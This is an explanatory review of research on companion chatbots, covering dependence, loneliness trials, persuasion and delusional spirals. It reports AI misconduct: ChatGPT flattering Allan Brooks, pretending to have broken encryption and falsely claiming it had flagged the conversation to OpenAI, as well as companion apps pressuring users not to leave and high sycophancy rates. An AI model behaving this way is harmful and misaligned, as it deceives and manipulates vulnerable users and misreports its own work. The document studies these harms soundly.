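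In an experiment that Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite, people who disclosed their feelings in a 25-minute conversation benefited emotionally and psychologically, whether they believed their partner was a person or a chatbot. A year of such conversations may have different effects. To find out whether confiding in a companion chatbot makes people worse off, researchers would have to randomly assign some users to confide in it and others to keep the conversation light, then follow both groups for months.

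## Constant availability and emotional dependence

Several trials have randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot every day for three or four weeks, in some cases about their personal lives. Random assignment lets researchers separate the chatbot's effects from the unhappiness that leads many people to use one. These trials also provide the best evidence on whether people come to depend on a companion that is always available, though they are too short to show the effects of confiding in one for a year.

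### How dependence could develop

Someone who feels lonely at one in the morning can open an app and feel better within minutes. People are more likely to repeat an action that relieves an unpleasant feeling when the feeling returns, which psychologists call negative reinforcement. A friend may be asleep, so the person has to put up with the loneliness or deal with it another way. A chatbot answers every time, and the person may eventually open the app out of habit, without considering other options.

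Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects", according to Harvard's D3 Institute. They combine instant access, steady affirmation and little risk of rejection, which human relationships rarely do. De Freitas thinks attachment to a companion can be healthy but may become dysfunctional if the companion responds inconsistently. Traumatic bonding theory likewise predicts more persistent attachment to an erratic partner than to a reliable one.

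Dependence could also grow because users get less practice dealing with people. A friend who never hears about a user's worries is less likely to share their own. The user has fewer occasions to ask for help, wait for an answer, clear up a misunderstanding or listen. Dealing with people may come to seem harder, which makes the chatbot even more attractive.

People can keep wanting something they no longer much enjoy, as many smokers do. Psychologists therefore distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the urge to seek it out again. The two usually rise and fall together, so it is a warning sign of dependence if a user enjoys a chatbot less each week but misses it more.

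### Heavier use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). In the revised version of the paper, none of the conditions had a significant effect.

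People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the trial. But participants chose how much to use it, so this is only a correlation. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to the chatbot more. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether they would have been better off without one.

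A longer study tried to establish which comes first, loneliness or chatbot use. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults over 12 months. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*, 2,149 people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia took part, and 979 answered all four surveys.

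The answer depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to feel more isolated later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, greater chatbot use did not significantly predict a later decline, but people who felt less connected tended to use chatbots more afterwards. Both patterns could be true, in which case loneliness and chatbot use would reinforce each other.

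Evidence about the order of events is stronger than a single survey, but it does not prove cause. A person whose marriage is failing may turn to a chatbot in March and feel isolated in July because of the marriage. "Social use" also included asking for advice on life decisions, which many people do without seeking company. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution, but the Star's *Lonely?* (2026) presented the research as a clear answer to whether chatbots make people less lonely. Zhang and colleagues, who followed Character.AI users for a year, had the same difficulty separating cause from effect.

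### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* by controlling how strongly a chatbot's behaviour encouraged a relationship with the user. They did this by adjusting the internal calculations of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which pass through many layers of calculation before the model produces each word. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, one friendly and personal, the other formal and distant. From these they found a list of numbers, v, that makes friendly replies more likely when added at one of the middle layers. If h is the model's own list of numbers at that point, the altered list is

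h + λ × v,

where the researchers choose λ. At λ = 1 the chatbot jokes, professes feelings, claims to have had experiences and shows an interest in the relationship. At λ = −1 it is impersonal, and at λ = 0 it behaves as usual. The trial used these three settings and the two halfway between them.

The researchers could have used written instructions such as "be warm" instead, but users can often persuade a chatbot to abandon its instructions. In a test, simulated users asked the models to change their manner partway through a conversation. Models that had only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points.

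In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's level of warmth, the subject (personal and emotional matters, or British policy) and whether the chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other, so comparisons between the studies are weaker evidence than comparisons within them.

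A third of the participants had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Most of those users had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used one designed for companionship.

### Less liking, more wanting

The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones. All ratings are on a scale from 0 to 100.

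| Rating | Average lead of the warm versions (points) | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 | The lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2, which could be chance | No clear change |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 | Rose in general, and faster with warmth |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 | Fell in general, and faster with warmth |
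| Seeing the chatbot as more of a friend than a tool | 14.5 | No clear change after the first week |

The warm chatbots lost much of their lead in appeal, but more than half of the change came from people growing to like the cold ones. Ratings of how engaging the warm versions were fell by only about three points in 20 sessions. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of the week rose by about two points a week on average. Kirk and colleagues see this as a separation between liking and wanting.

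The rise in sadness came mostly in the last week, which makes it harder to interpret. In the first three weeks, participants knew they would talk to the chatbot again on Monday, but in the fourth they were about to lose it for good. The greater loss may have made them sadder even if their attachment had not grown. The average rating was also below the midpoint of the scale. The difference between the warm and cold versions is more reliable, because both groups faced the same loss at the same time.

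The researchers also looked for signs of attachment in people's behavior. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session. Politeness may explain many of these farewells, and people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions overall than to the cold ones. But those who said goodbye reported much more sadness than those who didn't (66 points against 36).

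Talking to the warm versions also raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship by 5.8 points. Discussing emotional subjects raised it by 7.5 points compared with discussing policy. Neither had a detectable effect on people who had only one session.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at the halfway setting for warmth, λ = 0.5, and were lower at full warmth. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people recoil when a machine expresses too much feeling or claims to have lived a life. They also tested 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found more relationship-seeking behavior in newer ones. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to λ of about 0.28, fairly close to the peak.

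Companies commonly train models on people's reactions to single conversations, and warmth has its greatest advantage in the first session. Kirk and colleagues argue that these reactions overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot after a month. Training on them could therefore produce companions that encourage dependence, even if the company only wanted to please its users.

Participants noticed when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, rating its recall at 84 points with memory and 33 without. But memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the chatbot, and only small effects on a few other ratings. Among chatbots without memory, participants thought the warm ones remembered more than the cold ones, so warmth may create much of the impression that a chatbot knows them. Memory might matter more over a year, when there is more to remember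 and users would lose more by switching to another chatbot.

After a month, a chatbot's warmth had made no detectable difference to users' emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a warm chatbot than a cold one, but this benefit shrank over time. Those who discussed personal and emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. This was a randomised test of something close to confiding, and any harm was very small. The difference may also have arisen because the policy conversations did people some good, not because the emotional ones harmed them.

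Every session in the trial was short and took place on a weekday, so participants could not turn to the chatbot whenever they felt bad. The trial shows that attachment can develop even with limited access, but the researchers did not vary the hours of access, so they could not measure how much stronger attachment becomes when the chatbot is available all night.

### Short-term relief from loneliness

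Chatbots can make people feel less lonely for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) tested this in experiments that Knowledge at Wharton summarises. A 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a conversation with another person. A helpful chatbot without the empathy had a small effect, and one instructed to be useless had none. People also reported feeling less lonely when they talked to the friendly version every day for a week.

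Chatbot conversations that each relieve loneliness do not necessarily make a person less lonely overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nightly chat lowers someone's loneliness by 10 points on a 100-point scale for one of their 16 waking hours. This lowers their average loneliness over the day by about 0.6 points. If the chats replace a weekly phone call to a friend that would have lowered loneliness by two points all week, the person ends up about 1.4 points lonelier on average than they would have been without the chats.

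Li and colleagues, in *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, tested daily chatbot use with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student messaged a supportive chatbot, messaged a randomly chosen fellow student or kept a journal. According to The Star, loneliness fell by about 9% among those with a human partner and by about 2% in each of the other two groups. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot did improve negative moods.

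The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of kind words cannot explain its weaker effect. Students responded with empathy more often when their partner was human, and Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. The human partner was also a fellow newcomer to the university, who might become a friend. A stranger the student would never meet would be a closer comparison for a chatbot.

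Companion chatbots may help people more if they start out very lonely. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study of severely lonely college students in China. Those who used Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months than those who received standard psychological support. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Without a comparison group, though, such a decline is weak evidence, because people often join programmes when they feel worst and then improve anyway.

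### Trials with and without a chatbot

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano asked 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. But a trial of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

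Participants who wanted company more tended to see Replika as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a greater impact on their relationships with people. The measure of impact combined harm and help, so a participant who said that Replika had greatly helped their relationships got the same score as one who said it had greatly harmed them. This part of the study is also correlational, because the researchers did not assign people to want company or to see the chatbot as human.

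A much larger trial found harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) studied a sample of French adults, which Osmonbekov puts at 12,365 people. They asked half to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Those who talked to an AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood, and ate dinner alone more often. They still rated their AI conversations as pleasant, so people's enjoyment of a chatbot is a poor guide to its effect on them.

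The trial is strong evidence that encouraging the general public to have daily personal conversations with AI does not cure loneliness, but the harm may have been slight. According to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), even 8,000 participants would be enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, which most people would never notice. Participants also knew what the researchers had asked them to do and reported their own compliance.

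The instruction to talk about something personal each day may have been part of the problem, since people with nothing particular to discuss still had to find a topic. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, told Fortune that AI conversations may sometimes prolong brooding. People who open a chatbot only when they need comfort might do better, or they might do worse because they are the most likely to make it a habit.

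In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block access. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw more people in person, but their general well-being did not change detectably. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness remained, at 0.16 standard deviations.

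These participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The benefit of stopping therefore probably did not come from giving up an artificial friend. Some said they had begun asking relatives, friends or colleagues for things they would normally have asked an AI for, such as recipes and ideas for work. When an assistant is always available, people have less need to make these small requests, which also give them a reason to talk to each other.

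The result calls for some caution because about 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers corrected for this statistically. They also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone who felt unable to manage without it would have refused, so the trial provides little evidence about the most dependent users.

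### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Some researchers think that heavy use of chatbots can become an addiction. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who escape into role-play, treat a chatbot as a companion, or ask question after question in "epistemic rabbit holes". Their thematic analysis can describe such addiction but can't measure how common it is.

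Addiction usually means losing control over a behaviour and continuing it despite serious harm to health, work or relationships. Frequent use or fondness is not usually enough, since a person who talks to a chatbot for three hours a day might be neglecting their children or might be housebound and glad of the company. Researchers have no agreed definition of AI addiction and few well-tested questionnaires for it, so the word may refer to quite different problems in different studies.

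Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of their participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they describe as a sign of dependency. But about a quarter of participants would have fallen into that group by chance if ratings of liking and wanting had each risen or fallen at random. The increase in sadness when the trial ended would have put more participants in the group.

The difference between the randomised groups is more informative. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and about one more for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional subjects. At these rates, a product used by ten million people could affect hundreds of thousands of them, but the pattern is a possible early sign of dependence, not a diagnosis.

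Other results count against the idea that chatbots are inherently addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that a follow-up four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial found the word games more habit-forming than Replika. In the student trial, those who had messaged a person were more likely to continue afterwards than those who had messaged the chatbot. Zhao and colleagues asked people to give up AI for two weeks, and 81% of those who completed the final survey complied fully, although they had $80 to gain.

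These trials gave chatbots to ordinary volunteers and show that most people do not become addicted after a few weeks of use. Most of these volunteers would not become addicted to gambling either if researchers asked them to play for ten minutes a day. A small minority could still develop a serious problem, and trials with a few hundred participants would probably miss it. Kirk and colleagues think that displacement, in which chatbot use crowds out healthier activities, may describe most of what they observed better than addiction does.

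"Attachment" is a stronger word than some of the evidence warrants. A small child who is attached to a parent seeks them out when frightened and protests when they leave. Kirk and colleagues mainly measured agreement with one statement about being sad that the conversations had finished, which people might also say of a television series. Some users grieve when a company changes or withdraws their companion, so real attachment does occur, but the trials cannot show how many people have it.

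### Whether attachment makes people easier to persuade

People may follow advice from someone they are attached to because they trust that person or fear losing them. Both reasons could apply to a chatbot. Lindahl's *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (2026) describes the possibility that growing attachment makes people more susceptible to harmful suggestions. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are studying court documents from cases of alleged harm and simulating conversations between chatbots and artificial users. The court documents can show how a relationship went wrong, but they cover only the small number of relationships that ended in a lawsuit, and simulated users cannot form attachments.

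Few experiments have tested the link directly. The closest ones mostly vary how friendly a chatbot is during a short encounter. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, 2026), an AI assistant argued against expert recommendations in a fictional scenario with 407 participants. Participants had an assistant with a warmer manner, one that adapted its arguments to their context, one with both features, or one with neither. Those who trusted the assistant more were more persuaded, but warmth did not persuade them by increasing their trust, and warmth by itself reduced persuasion.

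*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025) provides a small hint in the other direction. Each participant had a text discussion with two AIs, one that tried to persuade them and one that played a fellow listener. Participants changed their attitudes more when the second AI appeared to be convinced, and most when the discussion had begun with an icebreaker. Getting acquainted may have helped, but an icebreaker creates very little attachment, and the experiment mainly studied the apparent agreement of another listener.

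The same limitation applies to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). In one of its experiments, 1,161 adults talked to a companion chatbot for up to 15 minutes, and some versions of the chatbot responded to their goodbye with emotional pressure, such as claiming to need them. After such a short conversation, participants had little reason to fear losing the chatbot.

Longer studies, such as the romance-baiting trial and the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, made people more familiar with the chatbot. They did not isolate the effect of familiarity on persuasion, because neither varied how long people had known the chatbot before the persuasion attempt.

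Kirk and colleagues' trial measured reliance with a score that combined two things: whether people used the chatbot's information or acted on its advice, and whether they wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions. Reliance was 2.7 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. The difference between subjects was larger. People who discussed personal and emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher than those who discussed policy, and the gap widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. If people increasingly act on a chatbot's advice about their own lives, it has influence over them. But the combined score may have risen mainly because people wanted to talk more, and advice about personal problems is easier to act on than an argument about taxation.

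The half of participants who discussed policy also rated their support for each proposal before and after the AI argued for it. These ratings could show whether the warm versions changed more minds than the cold ones, and whether any advantage grew over the month. The trial's main results do not include this comparison.

Warmth might also make a chatbot less persuasive by making it more agreeable. On a standard test, Kirk and colleagues' model gave sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear, 37% of the time at its coldest setting and 89% at its warmest, though these settings were more extreme than those in the trial. A companion that agrees with almost everything will rarely talk anyone out of a belief, but it could encourage them to act on one they already hold. An attached user with a bad idea may therefore be at more risk than one whose firm opinion somebody wants to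 change.

A direct test would need four groups. Two would spend a month with a warm chatbot and two with a cold one. Then one group from each pair would hear an argument from the chatbot they knew, and the other would hear the same argument from a new one. The effect of attachment would be roughly

(familiar warm chatbot − new chatbot) − (familiar cold chatbot − new chatbot),

where each term is the average change in opinion. The second bracket removes the effect of familiarity alone.

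Such a trial would have to be large. With 2,000 people divided equally, it could reliably detect an extra effect of about 0.25 standard deviations or more, over two-thirds of the total effect of Velez and colleagues' open conversation. Detecting an extra effect of 0.1 would take about 12,500 people, roughly as many as took part in the French trial.

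## Isolation from other people and the difficulty of leaving

Religious recruiters and abusive partners often cut people off from others on purpose. A chatbot could cut its user off from other opinions nearly as much without anyone intending it. Trials that last a few weeks can easily miss this, because friendships usually fade slowly. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the chat logs and accounts of people who say a chatbot harmed them.

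### How a chatbot becomes the main confidant

Friends and relatives sleep, go to work, tire of a subject and sometimes disagree. Suppose a man wants to talk about his divorce on 30 consecutive evenings. His sister listens four times before she starts to change the subject, and a friend listens twice. He has the other 24 conversations with a chatbot, although nobody has discouraged him from calling his sister.

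The opinions he hears change too. If his sister and his friend both think the divorce was partly his fault, and the chatbot takes his side, he hears the unwelcome view in only 6 conversations out of 30. He may call his sister less often because the chatbot is more pleasant to talk to. He drifts away from the people who disagree with him on his own, whereas an abuser has to find out about each friendship and interfere with it.

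Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to classify and summarise 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from December 2025, and found patterns that fit this description. In about 3,850 conversations, users relied on Claude to a moderate or severe degree. Most of these users had some human support, and Claude filled the gaps. About a quarter had no working support because other people were absent, estranged or unwelcome. Some dismissed therapy or their families as inadequate, or wrote that only Claude understood them. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether users had lost touch with people before or after they came to rely on Claude.

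### Allan Brooks and "Lawrence"

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living outside Toronto, came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. He gave his entire ChatGPT history to The New York Times, whose investigation also appears in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Brooks spent 300 hours on the conversation over 21 days, or about 14 hours a day. He wrote 90,000 words, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. At that pace, he spent as much time with ChatGPT in three days as Galanti spent at the Unification Church's camp in a weekend.

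Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT began on 6 May, when his eight-year-old son showed him a video about pi and he asked it to explain the number. The discussion moved on to physics, and Brooks remarked that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, saw this as the point when ChatGPT's replies changed from straightforward to flattering.

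By midnight ChatGPT had called one of Brooks's ideas "revolutionary". Brooks, who had not finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. Five days into the conversation, Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence. He reached the free version's usage limit in the first week and paid $20 a month to continue.

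Brooks still wanted proof, so ChatGPT started writing real programs to break the encryption that protects global payments. It made little progress and then pretended to have succeeded. Such a result would have been an emergency if true, so Brooks began to warn security specialists and government agencies with messages that ChatGPT had drafted. Only a mathematician at an American agency replied, and he asked for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the lack of other replies showed how serious the findings were, and that surveillance by a national security agency was "now probable".

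Brooks then texted his best friend, Louis, "Forget everything I told you." The story had given him a reason to keep secrets from other people, although no one had set out to isolate him. But he was never completely alone with it. Louis, who had known him for 20 years, thought he might be onto something and was a little jealous. Other friends were drawn in too, and ChatGPT's business plans included jobs for them. They worried about how much time he spent on it, but they couldn't judge the mathematics any better than he could.

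Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time. Near the end of May he described the discovery to Google's Gemini, a chatbot he used at work. Gemini put the chance that the story was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He then confronted ChatGPT, and after a long exchange it admitted that the work was not real.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later studied the transcript. *“AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户* (Nolan, 2025), an article in Fortune's Chinese edition, reports that Adler found ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. A user who believes this may think that a person is already dealing with the problem.

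### How agreement builds up

Brooks did what sensible people do when they have doubts, which is to ask. But he kept asking within the same conversation. As an illustration, suppose that he first put the odds that his formula was real at 1 to 1,000, and that he counted each reassurance as weak evidence, 1.2 times as likely if the formula was real as if it was not. Fifty independent reassurances would multiply the odds by

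1.2⁵⁰ ≈ 9,100,

which raises them to about 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. The replies were far from independent, however, because ChatGPT produced each one from a conversation that already contained earlier ones. If the first reply largely determined the rest, all 50 together were worth little more than one, and the odds should have stayed at roughly 1 to 830.

Toner compares chatbots to improv actors, who add to a scene instead of stopping it. The journalists tested this by giving two other models, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from Brooks's conversation and asking for the next reply. Both models responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they joined. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, they confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

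Gemini had rejected the same story when Brooks presented it in a new conversation. This suggests that a conversation's history matters a good deal, though the test was small and Brooks had asked Gemini directly how likely the story was. Starting a new conversation does not always help, because ChatGPT can now draw on earlier chats and may carry over their assumptions.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

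Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a romantic message from the user or the chatbot as after other messages. Very engaged users may both write romantic messages and stay longer, so this does not show that romance kept people talking. The researchers used an AI model to label the messages, and its labels agreed only moderately with those of human raters.

In the Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that distorted beliefs usually came from the user, and that Claude endorsed them more often than it invented something false. Users asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, and in most groups of similar conversations the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, including when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. Training on such ratings may therefore encourage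 the problem.

Short tests are unlikely to detect behaviour that develops over weeks, so *DelusionEval* (2026) argues for testing models on long, realistic conversations like those vulnerable people have, which general collections of chat logs do not capture.

### Later cases

Michigan Public (2026) describes a man called James who believed he had to rescue his chatbot. He came across the newspaper article about Brooks, and a few paragraphs in he thought, "Oh my God, this is what happened to me." Like Brooks, he recovered with help from outside the conversation. A similar story about another person may have been easier to accept than an argument from a friend.

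In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI. According to Moore and colleagues, the allegations include dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. Brooks is also suing the company. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), he claims that ChatGPT drew him into delusion and destroyed his reputation. One of the November lawsuits was filed by the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who killed himself in July 2025. It alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to ignore his family as his depression deepened. If this is true, the chatbot encouraged his isolation as well as giving him company that he lacked. But a complaint gives only one side's account, and the plaintiffs' lawyers choose which messages to quote.

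These cases are a poor guide to what usually happens. Chung et al. (2026) found that press coverage of psychiatric harm linked to AI concentrates on severe outcomes, particularly suicides of young people.

### How common such conversations are

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and that about 0.07%, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Stanford researchers also cite the company's estimate that more than a million users a week show suicidal intent when talking to its chatbots.

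These figures count people in distress, whatever the cause. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so ChatGPT would have many users with psychotic symptoms even if it had no effect on anyone's mental health. The figures do show how many people in distress a company's decisions about its chatbot can affect.

Sharma and colleagues looked for "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs about the world. It was severe in 0.076% of conversations, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. In 0.048%, the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. At 100 million conversations a day, the first figure would mean 76,000 severe cases daily.

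About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, these problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed.

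The classifications are approximate. An AI model's ratings were nearly always within one level of a human's, but there were only four levels, so this is a lenient test. The study also probably missed a lot of actual harm, because it could detect harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. It would not have counted a user who took advice from Claude, regretted it and never came back.

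The most alarming recent headline rests on weaker evidence about how often such harm occurs. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Dupré, 2026), an October report for Futurism, covers a paper in JMIR Mental Health by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London. The paper links emotional relationships with chatbots to "addiction-like attachment", worse psychiatric symptoms, harmful advice and self-harm, but mentions possible benefits such as short-term relief from loneliness. The full headline adds that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm, but the paper draws on existing research, so it cannot establish cause more firmly than the studies it collects.

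### Whether the users were already ill or isolated

People who have delusional conversations with chatbots may have been ill, or close to it, before they started. The Columbia University researchers interviewed by Columbia Magazine see no reason to think that chatbot use alone can cause psychosis, and suspect that the reported breakdowns involved people already near serious illness. Stevie Chancellor, one of Moore's co-authors, thinks AI can start a downward spiral but does not create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*.

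Experts disagree even about Brooks, who had no history of mental illness. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, read hundreds of pages of his chats and saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She also thought his use of cannabis, which can cause psychosis, was significant. Brooks replied that he had smoked it for decades without psychological problems. The therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional, but by then the episode had been over for weeks.

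In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports that the Human Line Project, a support group, had collected through an online form. Half came from people who said a chatbot had harmed them, and half from relatives, partners and others close to someone affected. Clinicians found signs of delusional beliefs in 102 reports, and in about half of those the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs.

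Across all the reports, 32% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis and 6% a psychotic disorder. These percentages are probably too low, because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses. Among the 95 people who reported their own experience, 55% had a psychiatric diagnosis and 8% had a psychotic disorder. The objection is therefore partly right, since many of these people had been unwell, but few had a diagnosed illness that typically involves delusions.

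In 45% of the reports, the clinicians thought the episode might be the start of a new mental illness. This figure is uncertain because they often disagreed on this question and could not examine anyone. People who contact a support group are also unlikely to be typical.

The evidence on isolation is no clearer. Of the reports, 57% described isolation as a consequence of chatbot use, not as an earlier condition. The form for relatives and friends included a direct question about whether the person had withdrawn from others, and about 84% of their reports described isolation, compared with about 31% of first-hand reports. Companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot, though only a fifth of the reports mentioned it, so some of these people were probably lonely before they began.

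*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compares people who discussed companion chatbots on Reddit with similar users who did not. According to Aalto University, posts by Replika users came to focus more on relationships, but also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the comparison groups' posts. Many of the 18 users interviewed said they had turned to a companion when they were lonely or grieving, or after a relationship ended. The comparison cannot fully separate the effects of the companion from the effects of the troubles that led people to use it.

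A chatbot can still matter when the person was already ill, because an illness can get worse. Gioino (2026) reports that Danish researchers found chatbot use may aggravate delusions and mania in people with a mental illness. Somebody who has barely slept or eaten for days also needs other people to notice. A friend who had talked to Brooks for 14 hours would probably have told him to go to bed, if only because the friend needed sleep.

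### Apps that resist a goodbye

Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that between 11% and 20% of users of companion apps say goodbye to the chatbot as they would to a friend, and that over half do on some apps after longer conversations. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave. Julian De Freitas and two colleagues examined how six companion apps respond to it. In 200 conversations with each app, they had a language model play the user, exchange four messages and then say goodbye.

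Five of the six apps sometimes used emotional pressure to keep the user talking. Chai did so after 13.5% of goodbyes and PolyBuzz after 59%, and the average across the five was 37%. The sixth, a mental health app called Flourish, never did, so companion apps can evidently function without these tactics.

The researchers then tested five of the six tactics in their experiment with 1,161 adults. After a polite farewell from the chatbot, participants stayed for an average of 16 seconds.

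| Tactic | Example | Share of the manipulative replies | Average stay after the goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Claiming to be hurt | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressing for an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds |
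| Refusing to let the user go | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as before | 3% | Not tested |

Some replies used more than one tactic. The hints were the most effective, and people who received them sent about 14 times as many messages as those who got a polite farewell. But they stayed less than a minute and a half longer. About three-quarters of the participants who wrote back repeated that they were leaving, so the tactics usually delayed a departure without preventing it.

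Hints kept people in the conversation by making them curious, while the other tactics tended to make them angry. Angry participants wrote more, often to protest, but their anger did not make them stay longer. One asked, "Are you threatening me?" Others remained polite, and one offered to come back that evening. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, and neither did guilt, perhaps because participants had started using the chatbot only 15 minutes earlier. Someone who has used a companion for a year might feel guilty about leaving.

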